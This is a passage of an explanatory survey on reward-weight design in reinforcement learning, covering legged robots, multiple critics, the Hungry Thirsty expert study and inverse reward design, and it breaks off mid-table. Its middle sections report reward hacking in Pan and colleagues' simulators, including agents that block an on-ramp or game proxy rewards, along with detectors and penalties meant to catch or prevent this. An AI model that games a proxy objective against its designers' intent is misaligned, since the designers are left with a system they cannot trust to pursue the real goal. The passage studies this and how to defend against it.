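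Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested ROGER on a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot over 500 training episodes, with at least ten repetitions per method. They chose the settings for each method by a systematic search. The alternatives included a fixed penalty and CRPO, an earlier method that switches to training on the penalties alone whenever they exceed a tolerance:

| Method | Speed after training | Tilt beyond the limit during training |
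|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed alone | About 0.6 m/s | Estimated probability of 0.85 |
| Fixed penalty | About 0.3 m/s | 3 of 25,000 steps |
| CRPO | About 0.3 m/s | 0 of 25,000 steps |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 of 50,000 steps |

The paper describes ROGER's robot as 50% faster than those trained with the fixed penalty or CRPO, but the speeds it gives make it about twice as fast. The fixed penalty kept the robot upright but made it slower, probably because it penalized small, harmless tilts, whereas ROGER's penalty weights are close to zero when the robot is level.

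A real robot of the same kind then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached 0.1 metres per second after about 10 minutes and 0.3 after about 40. Slack ropes on a wheeled frame were there to catch it if it fell. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong did not train the real robot with the other methods, so the trials show that ROGER can work on hardware but not whether it works better than those methods there.

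As a side effect of the method, the robot took short steps on flat ground and barely lifted its feet, which kept it stable while it tried out new movements. Its first attempts on a field of steps 4 to 10 cm high failed, and it learned to cross only after training began from a trot on the spot in which it lifted its feet higher.

On the Gymnasium hopper, ROGER's robots travelled 6.6 metres on average, 20% farther than those trained on the default reward. They also used 57% less torque and tilted 59% less, but these two comparisons favour ROGER because the default reward has no posture term and almost no torque penalty. In a fairer comparison, ROGER's hoppers travelled about as far as CRPO's, with 58% less torque and 53% less tilt. They still sometimes fell, since a hopping robot can lose its balance faster than the weights can correct it.

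ROGER does not set every weight. On the hopper, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong combined speed and the alive bonus into one main reward, so the relative weight of running and standing stayed fixed. The designer must also choose the limits, though a maximum tilt in degrees is easier to judge than a weight. Hard constraints go further by making the limit a condition rather than part of the reward. However, in studies that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite, four-legged robots trained this way still broke their limits about 300 to 1,300 times per 1,000 training episodes.

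### Separate value estimates for groups of terms

Many learning algorithms include a critic, a network that estimates the expected return from each state. An action's advantage is the difference between its result and the critic's estimate, and the algorithm makes actions with a high advantage more likely. With a single critic, the program adds up all the reward terms before computing the advantage, so a group of terms with large values can outweigh the rest.

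Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues gave their robot three critics, one each for walking, moving the arm and timing the footsteps. The program rescales the advantages from each critic to a common spread before adding them. If a designer multiplies every walking reward by 10, the walking advantages also grow tenfold, and the rescaling cancels the change.

Their results matched this reasoning. They multiplied all the walking rewards, or all the arm rewards, by 5 and then by 10. The policy with one critic learned only the task with the larger rewards, while the policy with three critics learned both tasks each time.

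This removes the weights between groups but not those within them. The reward still has 21 terms with hand-chosen weights, 12 of them in the walking group. One of these is a penalty of 400 for a fall, which equals the total alive bonus for 8,000 steps at 0.05 per step. Rescaling also gives the groups roughly equal influence, even if the designer considers some more important than others. A designer who cares more about the arm than about the timing of footsteps has to express that another way, such as with a new weight on each group's advantages.

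Separate critics can't make up for a missing term either. The real robot sometimes reached its shoulder joint limit and triggered a safety stop. Elanjimattathil Vijayan and colleagues propose adding joint limits to the training.

### Evidence that short rewards are enough

Some robots have learned to walk with very few reward terms. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with simple reward signals and ran the policies on real hardware. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a real six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes from a reward for speed alone, and a real four-legged robot that took about as long with a reward for speed and orientation. Their own four-legged robot used three terms. Seo and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms for humanoids, which is the strongest case because humanoids fall more easily than four-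 or six-legged robots.

In most of these examples, something other than the reward served the purpose of the missing terms. The six-legged robot had enough legs on the ground to stay upright whatever it tried. The four-legged robot with two terms had a separate policy for getting up after a fall. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong built their controller around a rhythm generator, so the robot only had to learn how to move its joints within a repeating cycle. Tan and colleagues let the user supply a reference movement when the reward alone gave too little control over the gait. Sleiman and colleagues' low-level controller learned its style of movement from recordings of a person, which replaced much of the usual manual reward shaping, but the higher-level policy still needed the 11 weights.

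A short reward also doesn't guarantee a sensible gait, since the reward for the cheetah on its back had only two terms. The Farama Foundation advises designers of new robots to start with a control-cost weight of zero and increase it as needed. The designer can then add each penalty in response to a fault in the robot's movement, and see whether it worked before adding another.

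## Traffic, glucose and epidemic simulators with misweighted rewards

Most of the failures described so far were discovered when someone noticed a trained agent behaving oddly, but Pan and colleagues introduced faults deliberately. They took four simulators, fixed a "true" reward for each, and wrote nine altered versions of these rewards, which they called proxies. They trained agents of varying ability on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, though only one of those five was misweighted.

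### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, a learned policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars, and the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. One road has an on-ramp where cars merge onto a highway, and another has a bottleneck. In the epidemic simulator, the policy receives COVID-19 test results and raises, lowers or keeps the restriction level, which runs from 0 to 4. In the glucose simulator, the policy sets insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. The fourth simulator is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies.

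The proxies have the three kinds of fault from the first section: wrong weights, wrong concepts (the "ontological" errors) and wrong scope.

| Simulator | Kind of fault | What the proxy changed | True reward fell as agents improved | Abrupt fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Wrong weight | Penalty for acceleration too low | No | No |
| Traffic | Wrong weight | Penalty for changing lanes too low | Yes | Yes |
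| Traffic | Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Wrong weight | Penalty for illness too low | No | No |
| Epidemic | Wrong concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Wrong weight | Weight on smooth movement too low | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong concept | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
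| Glucose | Wrong concept | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The harmful misweighting was too low a penalty for lane changes. Agents above a certain ability lost true reward, presumably by switching lanes whenever it saved a little time. With a low penalty for acceleration or for illness, better agents did not lose true reward. The Riverraid result is less clear. Pan and colleagues list the low weight on smooth movement as harmless, but in their plot of that misweighting over training time, true reward falls as proxy reward rises.

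The tally also depends on how one classifies the faults. If leaving out the political cost counts as a wrong weight, two of the five wrong weights did harm.

The penalty for shooting turned out to be harmless because it rewarded the plane for surviving without firing, and agents that flew well enough to do this also got further up the river, which earns points. Some agents instead found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

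### Cars that never merge

In the merging task, the true reward increases with shorter commuting times, while the proxy increases with average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the on-ramp and never merged, so those cars never reached their destinations. The average speed still rose, because the highway traffic flowed freely and greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp.

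Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and 5 are on the ramp. If the 5 merge, all 45 drive at 20 metres per second. If the 5 stop on the ramp, the other 40 drive at 25 and the average is 22.2, so blocking the ramp gives the higher average speed. A stopped car lowers the average by the same amount however long it waits, but its commuting time keeps growing. The two measures therefore agree well while all the cars keep moving, but not when one stops for good.

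Pan and colleagues classify this failure as the result of choosing the wrong concept to reward rather than the wrong weight. If the proxy consists only of average speed, no weight on it would get the cars off the ramp.

### Why stronger agents did worse

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' ability in four ways:

- **Model size.** They changed the width and depth of the policy network. Larger networks got a lower true reward on the merging road and in the epidemic and glucose simulators.
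- **Training time.** In Riverraid, longer training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.
- **Action resolution.** They rounded each acceleration on the merging road to a multiple of some step size. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Observation noise.** They changed how many people the epidemic simulator tests at random. More testing gives the policy a more accurate picture, and it tended to lower the true reward, with no clear effect on the proxy.

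In the epidemic simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions before infections had visibly risen. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy was good apart from the political damage, which the proxy ignored. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits.

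A wrong weight can make no difference to a weak agent and a large one to a strong agent. Suppose that a driver at the bottleneck earns 1 for each minute saved. The true reward subtracts 1 for each lane change, and the proxy subtracts only 0.1:

| Driving style | Minutes saved | Lane changes | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One well-timed change | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
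| Constant weaving | 5 | 12 | 3.8 | −7 |

An agent that lacks the skill to weave will choose the single lane change under both the proxy and the true reward, so testing it would not reveal the faulty weight. Once an agent can weave, the proxy return doubles and the true return drops from 1 to −7. The drop is abrupt because the agent switches driving styles. In the glucose simulator, the true reward fell gradually, perhaps because insulin doses can rise in small steps.

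If weaving saved no time, the same wrong weight would be harmless at any level of ability. Similarly, where wrong weights did no damage, the agent probably either could not gain by exploiting the underweighted term or lost little true reward by doing so.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent failure either. Pan and colleagues found this correlation across repeated runs of the same policy in every case they checked except the blocked ramp, but the true reward still fell as the agents improved.

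### The "true" rewards were also weighted sums

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print the formulas of several rewards that they attribute to Pan and colleagues. The true reward for the epidemic is

reward = −10 × critical − 10 × political − 0.1 × severity − 0.02 × change

Here "critical" is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, "severity" runs from 0 with no restrictions to 1 at level 4, and "change" is the number of levels moved in that step. The political term applies only when the policy raises the level while fewer than 0.5% of people are infected, critically ill or dead. It grows to 1 as that share falls to zero. The proxy is the same formula without the political term.

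These weights imply odd trade-offs. Raising the restrictions by one level when nobody is ill incurs a penalty of 10, the same as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown or one step with the entire population critically ill. Two such increases are penalized more than the strictest lockdown for the whole 192-step episode. The large networks failed on the true reward because they tightened restrictions early, which scores badly mainly because the weight on such increases is 10. With a weight of 0.1, early tightening might have been the best policy.

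The glucose case is even weaker. Pan and colleagues define the true reward as the cost of treatment to a patient who struggles to pay for it. The printed formula assigns a cost of 0.32 to each unit of insulin and about 0.13 to each blood sugar reading below 70 mg/dL, based on a price of $1,350 for a hospital visit. Apart from an enormous penalty for death, it assigns no cost to high blood sugar, the condition insulin treats. The agent they count as failing is the one that looked after the patient's health. Later papers on the same simulator swap the two rewards, treating health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

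The blocked ramp is the most convincing example, since hardly anyone would want an on-ramp that never clears. The papers describe the true reward as commuting time, but the printed formula for that road doesn't include it. The formula instead compares the cars' speeds with a target and adds penalties for short gaps and for acceleration. In the example with 45 cars and a target of 25 metres per second, the speed term is 0.8 if the cars merge and 0.67 if they block the ramp, so the printed formula also ranks merging higher.

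Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies to study reward hacking, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often engineers get rewards wrong. Four cases of wrong weights are also too few to tell how dangerous wrong weights are compared with other faults, and most of the experiments on agents' ability used a wrong concept instead. The results do show that a reward can appear to work with a small network and fail with a larger one. A designer who tunes weights on a small network and then trains a larger one on the same reward risks this failure.

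### Detecting a bad policy from its actions

Since an abrupt failure gives little warning, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect a bad policy without knowing the true reward. The program compares the new policy's actions with those a trusted policy, whose performance is acceptable but not outstanding, would take in the same situations. One version uses the average difference over a run, and another uses the range from the smallest difference to the largest.

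Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Fault | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Merging road, wrong weight | 81% | 76% |
| Merging road, wrong scope | 75% | 57% |
| Merging road, average speed for commuting time | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 89% | 74% |
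| Epidemic, political cost left out | 60% | 88% |

Neither detector was reliable across all five, and a designer would not know in advance which one to trust. The averaging detector did little better than chance on the blocked ramp, the most obvious failure of the five. The table also seems inconsistent with the earlier tally, which lists only one harmful wrong weight in traffic, while this test includes bad policies from two wrong weights.

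### Staying close to a known policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the reason a designer would choose average speed as a reward, which is that higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as an imitation of human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation in their driving is no evidence of what happens when cars do.

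Their remedy is to penalize the new policy for straying from the base policy. The agent maximizes

proxy return − λ√χ²

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy spends much of its time in situations that the base policy rarely meets. Laidlaw and colleagues set λ = σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy. They proved that a policy that beats the base policy on this objective also beats it on the true reward, provided that it does nothing the base policy never does. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The factor √(1 − r²) is 0.8 for a correlation of 0.6, and 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9.

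The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same state. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy by that measure, yet the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalizing differences in actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The detectors described above also compared only actions, so they can miss the same kind of drift.

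The table shows median true returns over five training runs, with cost as the glucose proxy. Numbers closer to zero are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
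| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, penalizing differences from the base policy in states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between that policy and one trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, the same penalty closed 11% of the gap, and the best variant, which used another measure and penalized differences in states alone, closed 21%. The epidemic base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. The best policy under the true reward is probably very different from those, so the penalty blocks good changes along with bad ones.

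These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who lacks the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. The formula for λ doesn't fully solve this, because the correlation r also depends on the true reward. However, the χ² penalty on states and actions worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

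### Repairing the proxy from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward instead of restraining the policy. They keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction to add to it, in repeated rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy *k* times each.
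3. Pair every run of one with every run of the other, and ask which of the two is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far, and start again.

Many reward corrections would fit the same answers, so the method favours those that leave the reward unchanged on runs the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse run rather than raising it for the better one. This suits a proxy that rewards some behaviour too highly, such as blocking a ramp. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed these preferences in a small grid world, the correction overvalued whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped looking for anything better.

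Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in the epidemic. A program generated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors. Over nine training runs, the method significantly outperformed all four alternatives, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, at some stage in the glucose and epidemic simulators. Its lead in traffic was not significant. The method also worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy, which makes it easier to use than a penalty that ties the agent to a good reference policy.

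In one test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the true epidemic reward and made the penalty for critical illness 20 times too small. With the printed weights, one step of the strictest lockdown then carries the same penalty as having 20% of the population critically ill, rather than 1% under the true reward. The method repaired this reward too, with fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. It still needed thousands of judgements to correct a single number, which a designer who suspected that weight could simply change. The method is worth using when nobody knows which term is wrong.

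Real people may also answer less consistently than the program did. In the grid world, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubled the noise in the program's answers, so that its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%, and the trained policies got worse. They also could not repair a proxy that contained no useful information, a randomly initialized network.

They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, results stayed the same or improved. In the glucose simulator, the true return eventually declined, so the repair held only for about as much training as they had used to find the faults. They recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

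## How experts choose reward weights and how often they get them wrong

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 22 of them had refined their latest reward this way. All eight driving teams that described their methods had done the same. Seven of the 24 practitioners had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

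Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for a small task with known rules. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts.

### A gridworld with four reward numbers

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells, with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

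The designer chooses four numbers, which are the rewards for a step on which the agent is:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] is the task metric, so any extra credit for not being thirsty is a shaping term. This reward gives no credit for drinking, but an agent that maximizes it will drink anyway, because the agent cannot keep eating otherwise. Every algorithm Booth and colleagues offered their participants could learn the task from this reward.

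### The same reward under different learning settings

Before the study with people, Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward function's success depends on how the agent learns. They let each of the four numbers take nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and added up the task metric over 2,000 training episodes. Then they changed one setting, trained new agents and compared the two rankings of the reward functions.

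Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every possible pair of rewards, one checks whether both rankings put the same reward ahead. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Tau | Pairs in agreement (approximate) |
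|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are algorithms that train neural networks. They take much longer to run, so Booth and colleagues tested them on only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the later study.

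A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, and Booth and colleagues apply the same idea to rewards. A reward is overfitted to one learning setting (an algorithm, its parameters and an environment) if some other reward does worse in that setting but better across a wider range of settings. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 were free of hunger on about 47 of the 200 steps, averaged over training, compared with about 6 for agents with a discount factor of 0.99. Booth and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,000 agents for each setting, so chance does not explain the gap.

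The low values of tau need careful interpretation. Changing the discount factor can change the best policy, as in the first section's examples. This can't explain the disagreement between learning rates, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best. But each score was an average of only ten runs, and random variation between runs pushes tau towards zero. The scores also covered all of training, so a sound reward ranked low if agents learned from it slowly.

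Some of the best-performing rewards were equivalent to the task metric. At a discount factor of 0.99, the top reward was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Since every episode has 200 steps, subtracting a constant affects all behaviours equally. For both PPO and A2C, the task metric itself ranked first among the 107 rewards.

### Thirty experts, one hour each

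The 30 participants came from four US research universities. They had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, train agents, and submit the best combination. They explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The first 12 struggled with the 6 by 6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the smaller grid.

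To judge a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy from the rules of the task, without training, and compared that policy's task metric with what the reward [0, 0, 1, 1] would produce. A poor result therefore came from the reward or the chosen discount factor, not from failed learning.

| Position of food and water | Rewards that worked, 6 by 6 grid | Rewards that worked, 4 by 4 grid | All |
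|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent corners, shortest route | 10 of 12 | 15 of 18 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Opposite corners | 4 of 12 | 10 of 18 | 14 of 30 (47%) |

The program picked a new layout each time a participant trained an agent, and participants knew that the reward had to work in every layout. Food and water are in opposite corners in a third of the possible layouts. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing such a layout, so bad luck in testing explains only some of the failures.

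Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on all the rewards these participants had tried, using their own fixed versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. The test is loose, because a margin of 4 steps per episode was enough and a participant with several earlier rewards had many chances to lose a comparison.

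In the clearest case, DDQN agents trained with participant P20's early reward of [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] were free of hunger on about 28 steps per episode. Agents trained with P20's submitted reward, [−5, 15, 5, 100], almost never ate. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is close to the early one with 0.05 added to each number. Neither the scaling nor the added constant affects the best policy here, so the agents probably failed because of the size of the numbers, which can disrupt neural network training.

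All but one of the participants (97%) shaped their rewards, though the task did not require it. Booth and colleagues gave them a motive by promising a $10 bonus to those whose agents ranked in the top ten on cumulative performance. If cumulative performance included the training period, as it did in the computational study, a shaping term that sped up learning could have earned a participant the bonus.

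The 53% failure rate comes from a study that used one small gridworld and no robots, so it does not estimate how often robotics teams get their rewards wrong. Seventeen participants were doctoral students, 12 were master's students or undergraduates, and one was a postdoctoral researcher. A robotics team with months to work would catch some of these errors, but it would have to choose many more weights, wait much longer for each training run, and often work without an exact task metric.

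### Participant P25 and the agent that only drinks

Booth and colleagues attribute most of the invalid rewards to participants rating how good it is to be in each state. Of the 30 participants, 83% chose reward values this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent may spend more time in some states than in others.

Participant P25 gave a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. P25 considered hunger alone better than thirst alone, so hunger got 0.3 and thirst got −0.35. Each judgement is reasonable, but the policy that earns the most reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

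A rough sum shows why. On the 4 by 4 grid, the walk between food and water takes up to nine steps. Suppose the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then becomes thirsty and walks back. Suppose also that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty. The whole trip takes 28 steps:

| Reward | Walk to the food | Ten steps of eating | Walk back | Whole trip | 28 steps of drinking |
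|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 2.7 | 10 | −9 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 4.5 | 10 | −0.45 | 14.05 | 14 |
| Task metric: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| P25's order, smaller gaps: [−0.05, −0.01, −0.03, 1] | −0.09 | 10 | −0.45 | 9.5 | −0.3 |

Under P25's reward, drinking earns more than twice as much as the trip. The agent in the table also doesn't get thirsty on its trip, but an agent gets thirsty during a nine-step walk about 61% of the time.

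The last row ranks the four states in the same order as P25 did, yet with its values eating is easily the better choice. P25's ranking was therefore compatible with a good reward. The mistake was in the gaps between the numbers, which determine how many steps of mild comfort at the water outweigh a meal. A person who rates states one at a time never considers that tradeoff.

P23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward P23 submitted gives 0.5 for exactly that state. When the food is three steps away, a trip yields about 11.4 and the same time at the water yields 8, so the agent eats. At nine steps, even a lucky trip only matches staying at the water, and the average trip yields less. Booth and colleagues computed the best policies and likewise found that P23's reward works when food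 and water are in adjacent corners but fails when they are in opposite ones.

### When the weights matter

In a study of simulated arm movements, designers had much more room for error. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a model of a human arm with 26 muscles. In their main test, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. A correct press brought up the next colour. The reward was

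reward = *w*(bonus) × correct press − *w*(distance) × distance to the button − *w*(effort) × effort

Selder and colleagues started from weights of 8 for the bonus and 1 for each of the others, and varied one at a time:

| Weight | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 to 100 | At 0.25 or below, the finger reached the button but rarely pressed it. From 0.5 to 100, without an effort term, every press succeeded. |
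| Distance | 0.1 to 10 | Little difference without an effort term. With two of the four effort formulas, low values could make the arm fail. |
| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Above 10, the arm failed the task with three of the four effort formulas. |

They describe the distance weights as spanning three orders of magnitude, although the listed values differ by a factor of 100, which is two.

Some weights can vary so widely because their terms rarely conflict. If one behaviour does better than another on every term, it has the higher return for any positive weights. Otherwise the order reverses at some ratio of the weights, as in the first section's example of metres and collisions. The designer can change the weights without affecting the order as long as they don't cross that ratio.

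An arm at rest uses almost no effort, so the effort term conflicts with the other two, and a large enough weight on it makes resting the best policy. The bonus and the distance term mostly favour the same movements, but they probably conflict at the moment of the press. A finger resting against the correct button has almost no distance penalty, while pressing it brings up a new, more distant target, so the bonus has to outweigh the added distance penalty. In the tests without an effort term, it did so when its weight was at least half that of the distance term, but not when it was a quarter.

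All the distance weights that Selder and colleagues tried were on the safe side of this threshold. Even with a distance weight of 10, the bonus of 8 gives a ratio of 0.8. A distance weight of 32 would give the same ratio as the bonus weight of 0.25 that failed, so the range of safe weights is wide but limited. In Hungry Thirsty, P25's reward for being only hungry conflicted directly with leaving the water, and a nine-step walk put that reward on the wrong side of the threshold.

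Weights on the safe side of a threshold can still affect learning. Raising the bonus from 8 to 50 and then to 100 did not change the trained arm's success rate, but it increased training from 12 million steps to 17 million and then 24 million. A weight's effect also depends on how often the agent can collect the term. In another task, the arm earned the bonus at every step that its finger stayed inside a moving target, and a weight of 8 made it less accurate than weights of 1 or below.

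Selder and colleagues recommend starting with a distance term and a bonus, and adding an effort term only if the movement is unstable. On a typing task, simulated hands trained this way reached an error rate below 10% after 2 million training steps, whereas earlier work had needed 5 million steps and two-stage training. They did not test penalties for failures such as falls, which cause much of the difficulty in choosing weights for legged robots. They also varied the reward but not the learning algorithm, so their results do not contradict the finding that a reward can suit one algorithm and not another.

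### Separating the task from the hints

Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write two reward functions, one that defines the task and one they can tune to help the agent learn. Knox gives similar advice in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and recommends plotting both returns during training. If the return with shaping rewards keeps rising while the return without them falls, the agent is collecting shaping rewards while getting worse at the task.

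Knox also favours rewards whose return has a plain meaning. With −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal, the return is minus the number of steps taken. With 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the expected return is the probability of winning. P25's four numbers do not add up to a quantity that a person could check against the task in this way.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

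An older proposal accepts that designers will make mistakes and asks the robot to allow for them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the environment the designer had in mind:

probability of writing the reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

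The number β represents how reliable the designer is assumed to be. The program uses β and the written reward to infer a range of rewards that the designer might have meant.

In one example, a robot should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps without lava, but its real surroundings contain some. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the written reward is no evidence of how the designer would weight lava. The robot therefore considers many possible weights and plans for the worst of them, so it goes around the lava. In simulation, this cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a program that first classified the terrain. The program misled the literal robot when it classified lava as the target. The cautious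 robot had more trouble inferring the intended reward, because the classification is not a weighted sum of the sensor readings.

Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test their method with human designers or with rewards that weren't weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) built on the method and no longer required the true reward to be a weighted sum, as long as a program can still estimate how probable each candidate reward is.

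The Hungry Thirsty study partly supports the central assumption of inverse reward design, that a reward works in the environments it was designed for. About 11 of the 30 submitted rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, as one would expect if designers fit a reward to the cases they have in mind. But five failed even in the easiest layout. If a reward makes the agent drink forever in the designer's own tests, inverse reward design would treat endless drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted.

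### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) propose a score that designers can use to check a reward function without training an agent. A person ranks a set of recorded runs, and the score is Kendall's tau between that ranking and a ranking of the same runs by their return under the reward function being tested. Pairs of runs that are tied in only one ranking bring the score closer to zero. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the runs share a distribution of starting states and have no time limit.

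In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, though a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings of these four outcomes agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to pick the better of two Hungry Thirsty rewards. Without the score, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With it, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. They also rated the task as less demanding with the score. However, the program generated the "expert" ranking of 12 runs from the task metric, so the ranking had no human error, and the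 study did not count the time a real expert would need.

Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 other practitioners to set all eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. Everyone could see whether their weights gave the higher return to the run that an expert preferred, and six of the 11 also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and the 20% average came from one person whose agents landed almost every time and four whose agents never did.

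Some of the failures were plain errors. Two participants, one in each group, gave a positive weight to the change in distance from the pad, which rewards flying away from it. One of those without the score gave 20 for a crash. Others were harder to see:

| | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Leg contact | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Landed on the pad |
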